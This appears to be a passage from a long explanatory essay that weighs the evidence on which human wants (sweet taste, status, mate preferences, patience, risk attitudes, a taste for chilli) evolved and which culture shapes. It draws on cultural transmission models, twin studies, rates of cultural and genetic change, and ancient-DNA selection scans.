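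They also compared men with other male primates, for which the correlation between rank and mating success was 0.80. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between men and other male primates, because the primate figure is based only on matings, while the human one includes surviving children. Greater mating success doesn't always lead to more children. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* found that men with more masculine traits overall did better at mating, but it found no significant link with having more children. It may have missed one, because far fewer studies had measured children.

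The bigger problem is that these studies measure men's status, not how much they want it. A tall man may have more children without caring about his rank, and a man with many grown sons may gain influence because of them. People could also pursue status without any inborn desire for it, as in Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite's model. So we have good evidence that status helped men reproduce in many societies, but much weaker evidence that selection made people want status itself. The results don't cover women, and the relationship between status and family size looks different in rich countries today.

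### Partners

The best-known survey of what people want in a partner is the psychologist David Buss's *Sex differences in human mate preferences* (1989), which covered about 10,000 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Buss had predicted that women would care more about a partner's ability to provide for children and that men would care more about signs of fertility, such as youth. Women gave more weight than men to good financial prospects in 36 of the 37 samples. In all 37, men wanted a younger partner, by 2.7 years on average, and women wanted an older one, by 3.4 years.

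Many of the 37 samples were chosen for convenience and were better educated than their countries' populations, so they do not represent whole cultures. But Walter and colleagues repeated the survey with 14,399 people for *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (2020) and again found these differences.

Women's stronger preference for partners with money, at least, could be learned. In most countries men have earned more and controlled more property, so a woman who wanted a comfortable life had good reason to look for a husband with good financial prospects. If that explains the preference, the difference between the sexes should shrink as women gain opportunities of their own. For *Stepping Out of the Caveman's Shadow* (2012), Marcel Zentner and Klaudia Mitura surveyed about 3,000 people in ten countries and reanalysed Buss's data. As this explanation predicts, men's and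 women's preferences in both datasets were more alike in countries with more gender equality.

Walter and colleagues found a weaker link with equality. Couples in more equal countries were closer in age, but equality did not reliably predict sex differences in the other preferences. The disagreement is hard to settle by comparing countries, because the samples include only a few dozen, neighbouring countries share much of their history, and equal countries also tend to be rich.

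Even a clear result would not decide between the explanations. An evolved preference could respond to circumstances, so that women care less about a partner's earnings when they can support themselves. This idea is reasonable, but it makes the theory compatible with the sex difference either shrinking or staying the same. Anyone who defends it should first say how much the difference ought to shrink, and for whom. The evolutionary explanation is stronger for men's preference for youth, which is more directly connected to fertility. A wife's earning power would, if anything, be a reason to prefer someone older.

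### Patience

Most people would rather have £100 today than in a year. Economists use a discount rate to measure how much extra people want in return for waiting. At a rate of 5% a year, £105 next year is worth as much to someone as £100 now. Several economists have tried to use data on births and deaths to calculate the discount rate that natural selection should have produced.

Suppose a population grows by a factor λ every year. A child born next year will then make up a smaller share of it than a child born now, by a factor of 1/λ. The parent may also die before next year. If she survives with probability S, a birth planned for next year is worth S/λ of a birth now. This gives a discount rate of

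r = ln λ − ln S,

which is the population's growth rate plus, very nearly, its death rate. With growth of 1% and a death rate of 2%, r is about 3%. If food contributes to births in a similar way at every age, people should discount food at the same rate.

Over the long run, though, population growth must have been close to zero. A thousand people whose numbers grew by just 0.1% a year would have about 480 billion descendants after 20,000 years. That leaves only the death rate, which Robson and Robalino put at perhaps 2% a year.

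The anthropologist Alan Rogers reached a similar figure in 1994 by a different route, which Collins explains in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*. Rogers considered a mother who could give something up at, say, age 20 so that her daughter would have more at the same age. The daughter carries half of her mother's genes, so with no population growth the benefit counts for half as much a generation later. If a generation lasts 30 years, the discount rate is ln 2 / 30, or 2.3% a year. Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes objected that a mother could help her daughter at many other ages too. Once the model allows for this, the answer depends on the risk of death at each age, and the model no longer gives a single rate.

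Observed discount rates are higher than 2%. Collins writes that measured rates are typically above 10%. Robson and Robalino think that about 5% covers most estimates made outside the laboratory, and they doubt that people are as impatient as experiments suggest.

Robson and Larry Samuelson have proposed that disasters account for the difference. The formula above implies that r equals the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died. Robson and Robalino estimate this rate for the Ache, foragers in Paraguay. If women have children from 15 to 45, with a 15% chance of a daughter each year, and nobody dies before 45, the population grows by about 5.5% a year. Ordinary deaths at 2% a year would leave growth of 3.5%, which could not have lasted, so something else must have kept numbers down.

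Rare disasters that hit everyone at once could greatly slow long-run population growth without making life look very dangerous in most years. Suppose 97% of people die in one year out of a hundred. This adds only about one percentage point to a person's average yearly risk of death, but it reduces long-run growth by about 3.5 points, because each disaster multiplies the whole population by 0.03. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins compares the population's history to a saw-tooth, with long rises and sudden drops. The rises determine how much an early child is worth, so people should discount at 5.5%.

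The arithmetic is right, but the disasters would have to be very frequent. Robson and Robalino point to genetic evidence that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. One crash of that size slows growth by only about 0.0005% a year when averaged over 900,000 years. To close the gap, such a crash would have to happen roughly every 130 years. Smaller disasters would also close it if they killed half the population about once every 20 years. That may be more realistic for small bands, but nobody has shown that it happened, and the model includes disasters mainly to close the gap.

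Most of foragers' food would not keep, but Robson and Robalino argue that foragers still had reason to be patient because they invested heavily in children. Among the foragers for whom they report data, children eat far more than they produce for many years, and adults later make up the difference. People also made bows and arrows, which took effort at once and brought benefits later.

Many people are also more impatient about a delay that starts now than about the same delay in the future. They might take £100 today over £110 next week, but prefer £110 in a year and a week to £100 in a year. *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, by Collins, Baer and Weber, describes an explanation by Peter Sozou. If someone does not know how dangerous her surroundings are, every week she survives is a sign that they are fairly safe, so she should discount later weeks less. The explanation is clever, but the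 behaviour was known long before Sozou proposed it. The paper concludes that evolutionary theory has so far been little help in determining actual discount rates.

A better test is whether populations whose ancestors had high death rates and high birth rates are less patient today, as Robson and Robalino predict. A survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries found Swedes to be among the most patient and Egyptians to be fairly impatient. If someone could estimate death rates in both places over the last few thousand years, they could check the prediction against these results. Even if the prediction held, it wouldn't show whether parents passed on their patience through genes or by example.

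### Shared and individual risk

The theory of risk makes the more surprising prediction that selection should make people more averse to a risk shared by everyone than to one each person faces independently, even when the individual odds are the same. Suppose, ignoring sex, that each member of a large population has either one or three offspring with equal odds. If a separate coin toss decides for each member, about half have three and the population doubles every generation. If one toss decides for everyone, the population multiplies by 1 or by 3 each generation and grows more slowly over time, like the erratic line in Brandon's example.

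This result depends on how the model treats age. Robatto and Szentes showed that the difference disappears if births happen continuously and age does not affect birth or death rates. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, found conditions in which shared risk to births speeds up growth at young ages but slows it at older ages. The theory could therefore accommodate a dislike of shared risk, indifference to it or, in some cases, a liking for it.

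Ryan Oprea and Robalino worked out what each version implied for ordinary gambles and then ran experiments, which Robson and Robalino describe. Participants chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. They earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone who did not mind risk would stack 25. Participants playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

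Each participant also played one of three versions with 30 other people:

- In one, the participant chose a height for all 31 stacks, and the same laser fired at all of them. People took less risk than when they played alone.
- That could be because they did not like gambling with other people's money. In another version, they chose only for themselves but still shared the laser with the others. They again took less risk.
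- They might have been copying the others, whose stacks they could see. So in the remaining version their own stack hung from the ceiling, and they tended to win when the others lost. The extra caution disappeared. People took slightly more risk than when alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The design is good and the results go in the predicted direction, but the effect was small. Oprea and Robalino summarise each person's attitude to risk with a number that is 1 for someone who does not mind risk and lower for more cautious people. It averaged 0.738 for people playing alone and was 0.0118 lower when they chose for everyone. For someone with the average score, that difference is about a fifth of a box.

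People could also have learned to dislike shared risk. If my roof leaks, I can stay with a neighbour, but if a flood hits the whole street, I cannot. Someone who has learned this from ordinary life might be a little more careful when everyone could lose together, even in a game where sharing the risk makes no difference. Or participants may enjoy being ahead of the others, which they cannot be if everyone loses. The experiments do not rule out either explanation.

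Robson and Orr (2021) use the same idea to explain why people invest much less in shares than their caution in other settings would suggest. A stock market crash hits many people at once, so it is a shared risk. This explanation gives the idea some support, but less than the experiments do, because economists had known about the puzzle for decades and already had several explanations.

### From well to poorly supported

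Sweet taste has the best support, because other animals have lost and regained it largely in line with what they eat. Sexual indifference to childhood companions comes next. The strongest evidence for it is from people and includes a detailed prediction about cues that would be hard to explain by upbringing.

Men's preference for younger partners probably ranks third, since it has appeared in every large survey and is clearly connected with fertility. The desire for status is close behind. Its benefits are better documented than those of almost anything else on the list, but there is less evidence for the desire itself. The case for women's preference for partners with money is weaker, because women have had good practical reasons that could also explain it.

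Evolutionary theory correctly predicts that people dislike shared risk, but the effect is small and has at least two other explanations. The case for evolved discount rates is the weakest. The models give a plausible reason for people to be somewhat impatient, but the rates they produce range from about 2% to 5.5%, depending on the number of disasters, which nobody has been able to count.

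## How culture changes what people want

Women may have learned to want partners with money, and people may have learned to dislike risks they share with everyone else. Whether these explanations are plausible depends on how people pick up wants from one another and how much those wants can differ from the ones they were born with.

Culture can also change behaviour a great deal without changing anyone's wants, so it helps to separate four of its effects:

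- It gives people new means to old wants. Everyone wants to be warm. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, describe how the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic managed it with caribou-skin clothing, snow houses and lamps that burned seal fat.
- It changes what an old want attaches to. Most people want to be admired, but on the Micronesian island of Pohnpei men earned admiration by growing enormous yams for feasts. Boyd and Richerson used this example in their 1985 book.
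- It adds wants that nobody is born with. Small children dislike the burn of chilli, and in much of the world they grow up to enjoy it.
- It changes the price of acting on a want. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, describe how the medieval Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, eventually banned marriage even between sixth cousins. Two distant cousins might want each other as much as before, but marrying had become riskier.

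Only the yams and the chilli involve a change in what people want. One way to tell whether a want has changed is to ask what people would do if the old conditions came back. If cousins had started marrying again as soon as the Church stopped enforcing its ban, the ban would have changed only the penalty for doing so, but if they had come to find the idea repugnant, it would also have changed what they wanted. A penalty that lasts for centuries can probably both deter people and change what they want.

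### From whom people learn

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the biologist Marcus Feldman adapted the mathematics of genes and epidemics to culture. They distinguished three kinds of transmission: vertical, from parents to children; oblique, from other members of the parents' generation; and horizontal, between people of the same generation. In *Bringing culture back*, Janky (2024) calls this the classical model of culture and notes that economists and evolutionary psychologists accept it too.

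How a want can spread depends on whom children learn it from. If they learn it only from their parents, it can spread only if the people who have it have more surviving children than others do. If they also learn it from teachers or friends, it can spread even if the people who have it have few children or none.

Who people learn from most depends on what they are learning. In the 1980s, Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza asked Aka foragers in central Africa who had taught them each of about 50 skills, and the foragers named a parent about 80% of the time. People may give their parents too much credit, though, and children who learn skills such as hunting from their parents can still learn what to want from their friends.

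Boyd and Richerson added that learners are choosy. They may copy whatever seems to bring the best results (payoff bias) or copy people whom others respect (prestige bias). Boyd and colleagues illustrate prestige bias with Michael Jordan advertising T-shirts, though he has no special knowledge of them. Prestige probably matters more for wants than for tools, because anyone can see how far a neighbour's arrow flies, but it is much harder to see whether wanting a bigger house has done the neighbour any good.

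Learners may also be conformist, meaning they are disproportionately likely to adopt what most people do. Suppose a girl looks at three people at random and comes to want what most of them want. If 60% of people want to own land, the probability that she will want it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If only 1% want it, the probability is about 0.03%. Conformity therefore keeps common wants common and makes it hard for new ones to spread, unless someone prestigious holds them.

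### Why copying without understanding pays

In 1846 John Franklin's British expedition became trapped in the Arctic ice, and it spent its second winter on King William Island. All the men eventually died of starvation and scurvy, although the Inuit had lived in the area for at least 700 years. Boyd and colleagues point out that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to work out how to live there. But they lacked knowledge that no individual could have built up alone.

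People can use such knowledge without understanding it. Your uncle's bow might shoot farther than yours because he ties the sinew differently. His bow is also thicker and tapers less, and you don't know which feature matters, so you copy all three and get a better bow. The two useless features do little harm, and if many people copy successful hunters, bows will improve over the generations even if nobody knows why.

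In Fiji, food taboos keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating certain sea creatures that can carry toxins, which reduces fish poisoning. The women share these taboos but give quite different reasons for them, and they seem to have learned the taboos from prestigious women. A woman who insisted on a good explanation before following a taboo might well have eaten the fish and risked being poisoned.

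However, copying does not always make a population better off, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 with a simple model. Suppose the right behaviour for current conditions brings a benefit of 10, the wrong one brings nothing, and the effort of working out which is right subtracts 2. People who work it out always end up with 8. When imitators are rare, they copy people who have worked it out and get nearly 10 without the effort. As imitators become common, they increasingly copy one another's outdated behaviour, until they are right only 80% of the time and also average 8, which is what everyone would get if nobody copied.

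Boyd and colleagues describe two ways around this problem. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can also start from what earlier generations achieved and improve on it slightly, as with the bow. Both seem to fit human behaviour. Janky describes an experiment in Leipzig that compared about 100 young children with about 100 apes. The children did about as well as the apes in understanding space, quantities and causes, and were better only at learning from others.

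If copying others usually benefits people, selection can favour a general readiness to copy, even though people sometimes pick up wants that do them no good. For example, a young man who imitates the best hunter may get a better bow but also pick up the hunter's taste for gambling.

### A want that costs its holders children

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and Boyd and Richerson, modelled how a cultural trait can spread even though its holders have fewer children. In a simple version that ignores sexual reproduction, people without some want average one surviving child each, and people with it average 1 − c. All the children of people with the want learn it from their parents. Each of those children then converts b people of the same age.

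Take 100 holders, with c = 0.2 and b = 0.5. They have 80 children, who convert 40 others, so the next generation has 120 holders. As long as the want is rare, the number of holders is multiplied each generation by

(1 − c)(1 + b) = 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

The number of people who hold the want therefore grows by 20% a generation, although they have fewer children. If the holders' children converted nobody, b would be zero and the number would shrink by 20% a generation. Parent-to-child copying alone cannot keep such a want going, because the original 100 holders would have about 11 successors after ten generations and about one after twenty.

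More generally, the want spreads when b is greater than c/(1 − c). If a want leaves its holders with a fifth fewer children, it spreads when every four young holders convert more than one person between them. If it halves the number of children, young holders must convert more than one person each, on average, for it to spread.

As the want becomes common, fewer people are left to adopt it. Suppose a young person without the want adopts it with a probability of b times the share of young people who already have it. With the same numbers, a want that 1% of the population has at the start spreads to half of it in 23 generations and to more than 90% in 30. In the model, the want keeps spreading until everyone has it, and by then the whole population is shrinking by a fifth each generation.

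That last result depends on several things the model leaves out. People can give up a want, parents can keep their children away from those who have it, and some people may be harder to convert for genetic reasons. Measuring b outside a model is also difficult.

The formula gives zero for a want that leaves its holders with no children, because there are no children to do the converting. Such a want can last only if adults recruit other people's children or other adults. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that moved from England to America in 1774, grew to several thousand members by taking in converts and orphans. But each Shaker had to bring in one person over a lifetime to keep the numbers steady. When they no longer recruited enough people, the sect dwindled to a handful of members.

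### Learning to like chilli

Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, activates nerve endings that also respond to painful heat. The psychologist Paul Rozin wanted to know why anyone would enjoy the burn. He explained in WNYC's *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?* that he spent a month in a village near Oaxaca, Mexico, where people put chilli on nearly everything savoury. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) quotes him as saying that virtually everyone there over the age of five or six liked the burn.

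The village animals ate chilli every day too, in people's leftovers. According to WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), Rozin offered a few pigs and dogs a cheese cracker and a cracker with hot chilli sauce, and none preferred the hot one. So daily exposure, at least through leftovers, was not enough to make the animals prefer chilli.

A slowly rising dose does seem to be enough for people to come to like chilli. Rozin and Schiller (1980) reached this conclusion in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, using interviews, observations and measurements from Mexico and the United States. They found that people who liked chilli still felt the irritation and had come to enjoy it. The Scientist's *Why Do Some People Like Spicy Food?* notes that repeated exposure may also dull the burn. But enjoying the irritation is a new want, because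 numbness alone would only have made chilli easier to put up with.

Rozin and Schiller were less sure how people come to like chilli. It makes bland food more interesting, and children usually eat it in pleasant company. People may also enjoy their body's warning of danger when they know they are safe, as they do on a roller coaster.

Other animals can also learn to like spicy food. Rozin later published a paper on acquired preferences for it in chimpanzees, and Bennett Galef reported in 1989 that rats developed a stronger preference for peppery food after contact with other rats that had eaten it. People may be unusual in regularly serving spicy food to their children.

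The history of chilli is close to a test of whether upbringing can create a taste for it, though nobody has run a randomised experiment. Chilli came from the Americas and became a major flavouring in West Africa, South Asia and much of Southeast Asia only after Columbus. People there cannot have inherited a liking that evolved through eating chilli, because their ancestors had none before then. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, describes a rival idea, that people developed a taste for spices because they slow the spoiling of food. This might explain why cooks in hot countries kept using chilli, but it does not explain how children come to enjoy the pain.

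### The medieval Church and the family

Schulz and colleagues claim that the medieval Church's marriage rules made Europeans more individualistic, less inclined to conform and more trusting of strangers. These changes would affect much more of life than a liking for chilli does.

In many farming societies, people married cousins, lived with their extended families and relied on clans. Living this way rewarded obedience and loyalty to relatives. The Western Church banned cousin marriage and polygamy, did away with legal adoption and encouraged couples to set up their own households. Schulz and colleagues argue that people then had to deal more with strangers, and that their children grew up with values suited to doing so.

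To test the idea, they calculated how long each country had been under the Western Church and compared this with its rate of cousin marriage and with psychological measures from surveys, laboratory games and diplomats' unpaid parking tickets in New York. An additional 500 years under the Church was associated with 91% less cousin marriage. The correlation between time under the Church and a combined scale of individualism and fairness to strangers was 0.63.

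Countries differ in many other ways, so Schulz and colleagues also compared regions within European countries. Regions with a thousand more years under the Church differed from others in the same country by only about a tenth of a standard deviation in individualism, conformity and trust, which is equivalent to moving a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Among adult children of immigrants living in the same European country, those whose parents came from places with a longer history under the Church were also more individualistic and trusting.

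The original study acknowledges that history offers no decisive natural experiment. Passmore and Watts raise more specific doubts in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Countries with related languages often share both their religion and their family customs, so they are not independent evidence. In the original comparison, a century under the Church was associated with a drop of 0.24 standard deviations in an index of how strongly kinship organises society. Passmore and Watts got almost the same figure, 0.23, when they repeated the analysis, but it fell to 0.06 once they took shared language ancestry into account.

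They also question the direction of causation. In 874, for example, a church council at Douci made the children of marriages between third cousins ineligible for succession. Schulz and colleagues would say such rules changed the family, but church leaders could have been formalising a change that was already under way. Le Bris and Gay (2023), in *Distance to innovations, kinship intensity, and psychological traits*, think western European families were already small and independent. In their account, more complex families spread from early farming centres such as the Fertile Crescent, and western Europe was far away. Distance from these centres predicted kinship customs better than time under the Church did, but time under the Church was the better predictor of psychological differences within Europe.

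Henrich (2022), in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, defends the original explanation, which he co-authored. He points out that German dialects came to use the words for close family for in-laws, which fits the Church's view that a sister-in-law counts as a sister. The exception is Yiddish, whose speakers were not under the Church. He also cites the Mormons, whose leader introduced polygamy in nineteenth-century America on religious grounds, as proof that a religion can change marriage. A general change in European society does not easily explain the Yiddish exception, though this evidence concerns words rather than what people wanted.

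The link between family life and values is better supported than the claim that the Church caused it. Evidence from immigrants' children suggests that people keep something from their parents' country of origin, but even this evidence doesn't separate the effect of customs from that of genes, because parents pass on both.

### What twin studies can and cannot say

Researchers often use twins to separate the effects of genes and culture. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some preference than fraternal twins, genes are probably the reason.

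Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. The simplest estimate is twice the gap between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If willingness to take risks correlated at 0.20 in identical twins and 0.10 in fraternal twins, heritability would be 2 × (0.20 − 0.10), or 20%. In a 2009 study, David Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish twins choose between gambles and decide how much money to give to charity. Genes accounted for roughly a fifth of the differences in both, and the home the twins shared seemed to matter little.

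That last finding is some evidence against the idea that children get their preferences mainly from their parents, but a twin study detects only the effects of differences between families. If every family in Sweden taught its children to give to charity, the lesson could have a large effect on the whole country without changing the estimate.

Heritability also doesn't explain why a population changes. In 2012 Outi Törnwall and colleagues estimated from Finnish twins that genes explained 18–58% of the differences in how much people enjoyed spicy food and its burn, depending on the measure. But Finland had no chilli in 1400, so nobody there had a taste for it. Trade and cooking have since made spicy food available, and genes help to explain why some Finns enjoy it more than others.

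A substantially heritable preference can also change within a few years. *Fostering Patience in the Classroom* (2018), by Sule Alan and Seda Ertac, reports a randomised trial in Turkish primary schools in which some classes had lessons about imagining their future selves. Pupils who took the lessons made more patient choices with real rewards, and the effect was still there almost three years later. This is better causal evidence than anything on the medieval Church, although it concerns a smaller change.

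### Do genes hold culture on a leash?

In 1978 the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He thought the leash was long but would always constrain human values. He and Charles Lumsden developed the idea in *Genes, Mind, and Culture* (1981). They proposed that people inherit biases that make some customs easier to adopt than others, and that even a slight bias can shape a whole society because people also influence one another.

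An experiment by Tom Griffiths and colleagues, which Boyd and colleagues describe, shows that a shared bias can completely override what people were originally taught. Participants saw 50 pairs of numbers and then guessed the second number from the first. Their guesses became the training material for the next person in a chain. Some chains began with a straight line, some with a curve and some with random numbers, but by the fifth person all of them had produced a straight line, which people found easy to learn.

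Tooby and Cosmides make a different argument for the importance of genes. They compare the mind to a jukebox that holds the same records everywhere but plays different ones depending on where it is. Differences that arise this way are "evoked culture", as when people in a cold valley all eat more. One of their examples is food sharing among the Ache of Paraguay, who share meat widely but keep more of what they gather within the family. Hunting depends heavily on luck, so sharing meat protects everyone when their own hunting goes badly. If people everywhere have a mechanism that makes them share more when food depends on luck, groups could differ in how much they share even if people didn't learn their sharing habits from one another.

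Henrich thinks such a jukebox would need an implausible number of records. In traditional Sardinia, people shut their windows at night for fear of ghosts, and this also kept out the mosquitoes that carried malaria. It is hard to believe that genes specify a fear of ghosts for use in malarial regions. If local conditions triggered people's values, the children of immigrants should resemble their neighbours, but Schulz and colleagues found that they still partly resembled people in their parents' country of origin.

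Boyd and Richerson accept that genes constrain culture but think that culture can also affect genetic evolution, by changing which genes natural selection favours. Boyd and colleagues also doubt that inborn biases can explain the details of what people learn. For example, Plains Indians made short, flat bows strengthened with sinew because they hunted on horseback, and nobody is born with a tendency to make that particular bow.

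The bow is better evidence about technology than about wants, since the hunter who used it wanted meat like everyone else. Economic games better support the view that culture changes what people want. Janky reports that research in 15 small-scale societies found a preference for equal shares to be more typical of modern Western societies than of people in general. That looks like a difference in what people want, though players may also have differed in what they thought others expected of them.

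Genes probably limit culture's influence more for some wants than for others. Mexican families get nearly every child to enjoy the burn of chili peppers by the age of six, without any lessons. Taiwanese parents could make their children marry companions they had grown up with, but these couples' low birth rates and frequent divorces suggest that parents had less power over whether they desired each other.

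## How fast genes and cultures change

Culture usually changes faster than genes. Mexican children learn to enjoy chilli in about six years, and chilli, which came from the Americas, became one of the main flavourings in South Asian cooking within a few centuries. A gene variant can spread only as people are born, have children and die. This difference in speed limits how far genes could explain the differences between us and people who lived 100 or 10,000 years ago.

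### Arrowheads and beaks

Comparing an arrowhead with a beak requires a unit that suits both. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, used the darwin, which measures proportional change in size:

darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the beginning and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Perreault collected 573 rates of change for features of artefacts, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses, and 503 for the bodies of living and fossil animals. The rates averaged 4,709 darwins for the artefacts and 3,187 for the animals.

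These averages are hard to interpret, because change looks faster when measured over short periods. Suppose potters make bowls 20 cm wide one year, 21 cm the next and 20 cm the year after. The rate of change is almost 49,000 darwins over the first year but zero over the two years together. Even without such reversals, sizes cannot keep changing at the same pace, because an arrowhead ten times as long, for example, would hardly fly.

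Perreault therefore estimated how the rate falls as the period gets longer, separately for artefacts and animals, and compared the two over equal periods:

| Period | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Artefacts and living things change by about the same amount over a month, but over a thousand years artefacts change about seven times as much. The true gap may be larger, because the fastest cultural changes are probably missing from the data. When a style of pot changes abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the potters changed their habits or new people moved in. Some crafts, however, hardly change. Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

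### Songs and finches

In 2020 Armand Leroi and colleagues published a study that seems to contradict Perreault's. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they tracked 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a British medical journal. They measured things like how common loud guitars were in the songs and how often the novels dealt with grief. On the whole, these traits changed about as fast as the bodies of moths, snails and Darwin's finches.

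The choice of animals explains much of the disagreement. Biologists had studied these populations because they hoped to see them evolve, and the animals also breed at a young age. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that their generations last only about a year, and that the relevant comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. If evolution produces the same amount of change in every generation, humans, whose generations last 29 years, need 29 years to change as much as moths do in one. A song that changes as fast as moths do is therefore changing far faster than human bodies could.

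Leroi agrees that even the slowest objects in his study change faster than human biology. He still thinks the comparison with short-lived animals is fair, because about a year passes between a song and the songs it inspires. His results also depend on which traits he chose to measure. Medical journals cover many of the same topics as they did 50 years ago, although the treatments have changed a great deal. His team also had no data on computers or phones, which he expects would have changed very fast.

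Both studies measured things that people make, which can change while what people want stays the same. Leroi attributes the constant change in the charts to a steady taste for music that is a little new but not too new. In his account, when listeners have not heard much guitar rock for a while, it sounds fresh again, bands bring it back, and eventually people tire of it.

### Two speeds of change in values

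Surveys measure values more directly, though few go back further than about 1970. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart asked western Europeans to choose between goals for their country. He called goals such as keeping order and holding down prices materialist, and goals such as protecting free speech post-materialist. In 1970 materialists outnumbered post-materialists by about four to one, but by 2000 the two groups were about equal. Each generation's answers stayed fairly similar over time, so most of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones.

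Views on sex and the family have recently changed faster than that. Inglehart and colleagues reported in 2017 that acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality in rich countries was rising faster than generational replacement could explain. They used the World Values Survey, which has covered about 100 countries since 1981.

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed faster than generational replacement alone can explain. In the General Social Survey, support rose from about 11% in 1988 to 68% in 2018. If adult life lasts 60 years, about half of all adults are replaced in 30 years. Even if every new adult had supported same-sex marriage, replacement alone would have raised support to only about 56% (0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 100%), so many people must have changed their minds.

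Panel studies, which interview the same people several times, suggest that such lasting changes are unusual. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in American panels from 2006 to 2014. Most of the changes were temporary or looked like measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among young people and on prominent public issues.

So values seem to change at two speeds, and even the slower one is much faster than genetic change. If teachers and friends shape each new generation differently from the last, a minority view can become the majority view in a few decades. The mix of genetic variants cannot change that fast, because each generation inherits nearly the same mix as the one before. Still, these surveys mostly measure what people want for their country or will accept in others, which can change without changing what they want for themselves.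 For example, someone can come to accept other people's childlessness and still want three children.

### Ten thousand years of selection

Geneticists can now follow gene variants through time by reading DNA from old bones. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, April 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 living people.

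Migration makes such data hard to interpret. When farmers moved into Europe, their genetic variants became more common there, whether or not those variants were useful. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested whether knowing when a person lived helped predict which variants they carried, after accounting for how closely they were related to everyone else in the sample. They found 479 places in the genome where it did, each with a more than 99% probability that selection was responsible. Excluding a group of immune genes, the median selection coefficient, s, was 0.86%.

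What does 0.86% mean in practice? Suppose each copy of a variant has an advantage of s per generation, and consider its odds, meaning its frequency divided by the frequency of the alternative. The odds grow by a factor of about 1 + s each generation. For the variant to go from 10% to 90%, they must rise from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81. This takes

ln 81 / 0.0086 ≈ 510 generations,

or almost 15,000 years at 29 years per generation. On Akbari and colleagues' own scale it takes twice as long, because their equation counts time in units of two generations. In effect, 0.86% is then the advantage of having two copies of the variant over having none, and the journey lasts about 1,020 generations, or 30,000 years.

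Many variants will never spread to everyone in a population, because selection changes direction. One variant makes people who carry two copies very likely to develop tuberculosis. Its frequency rose from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases became common.

Selection was most visible in traits related to disease. The selected variants accounted for 5.7 times their proportionate share of the genetic differences in blood, immune and inflammatory traits. For behavioural traits the figure was 1.2, not significantly different from 1, so Akbari and colleagues detected no enrichment. Selection may still have acted on behaviour, because thousands of variants affect the brain, most of them very slightly, and selection on any one of them may be too weak to detect.

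When Akbari and colleagues added up many such variants, they did find that combinations that today go with more schooling, higher household income and better intelligence test scores became more common, by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations over 10,000 years. That is only a few thousandths of a standard deviation per generation. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago.

They warn against concluding that selection favoured intelligence or schooling as we know them. For most of the period nobody could read, and many of the same variants are linked to a lower risk of traits related to diabetes. The problem is even clearer with smoking. Variants linked to smoking today became rarer, but Europeans had no tobacco until after Columbus, so these variants could not have made anyone there smoke 5,000 years ago.

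The scan did find one strong signal related to a familiar want, the desire to drink alcohol. A variant of the gene *ADH1B*, which affects how the body breaks down alcohol, lowers the risk of alcoholism, and selection favoured it with an estimated s of 2.3%. The variant may have spread because of some other effect, so this result doesn't show that drinkers had fewer surviving children.

### How dairying changed digestion

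The best-known example of culture influencing genetic evolution concerns milk. Young mammals produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the sugar in milk. Most mammals, including most people, make much less lactase after weaning. About a third of the world's adults carry a genetic variant that keeps lactase production going, a trait biologists call lactase persistence.

Among hunter-gatherers such a variant would have been almost useless, because adults had no milk to drink. Once people began milking cattle, sheep or goats, an adult who could digest lactose had an extra source of food and fluid. If that helped her to raise more children, the variant would spread, and dairying would become more worthwhile as more people could drink milk. Different variants with the same effect arose separately in Europe, East Africa and Arabia, all places with a long history of herding, which is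 strong evidence for this explanation. Akbari and colleagues also found a clear sign of selection around the lactase gene.

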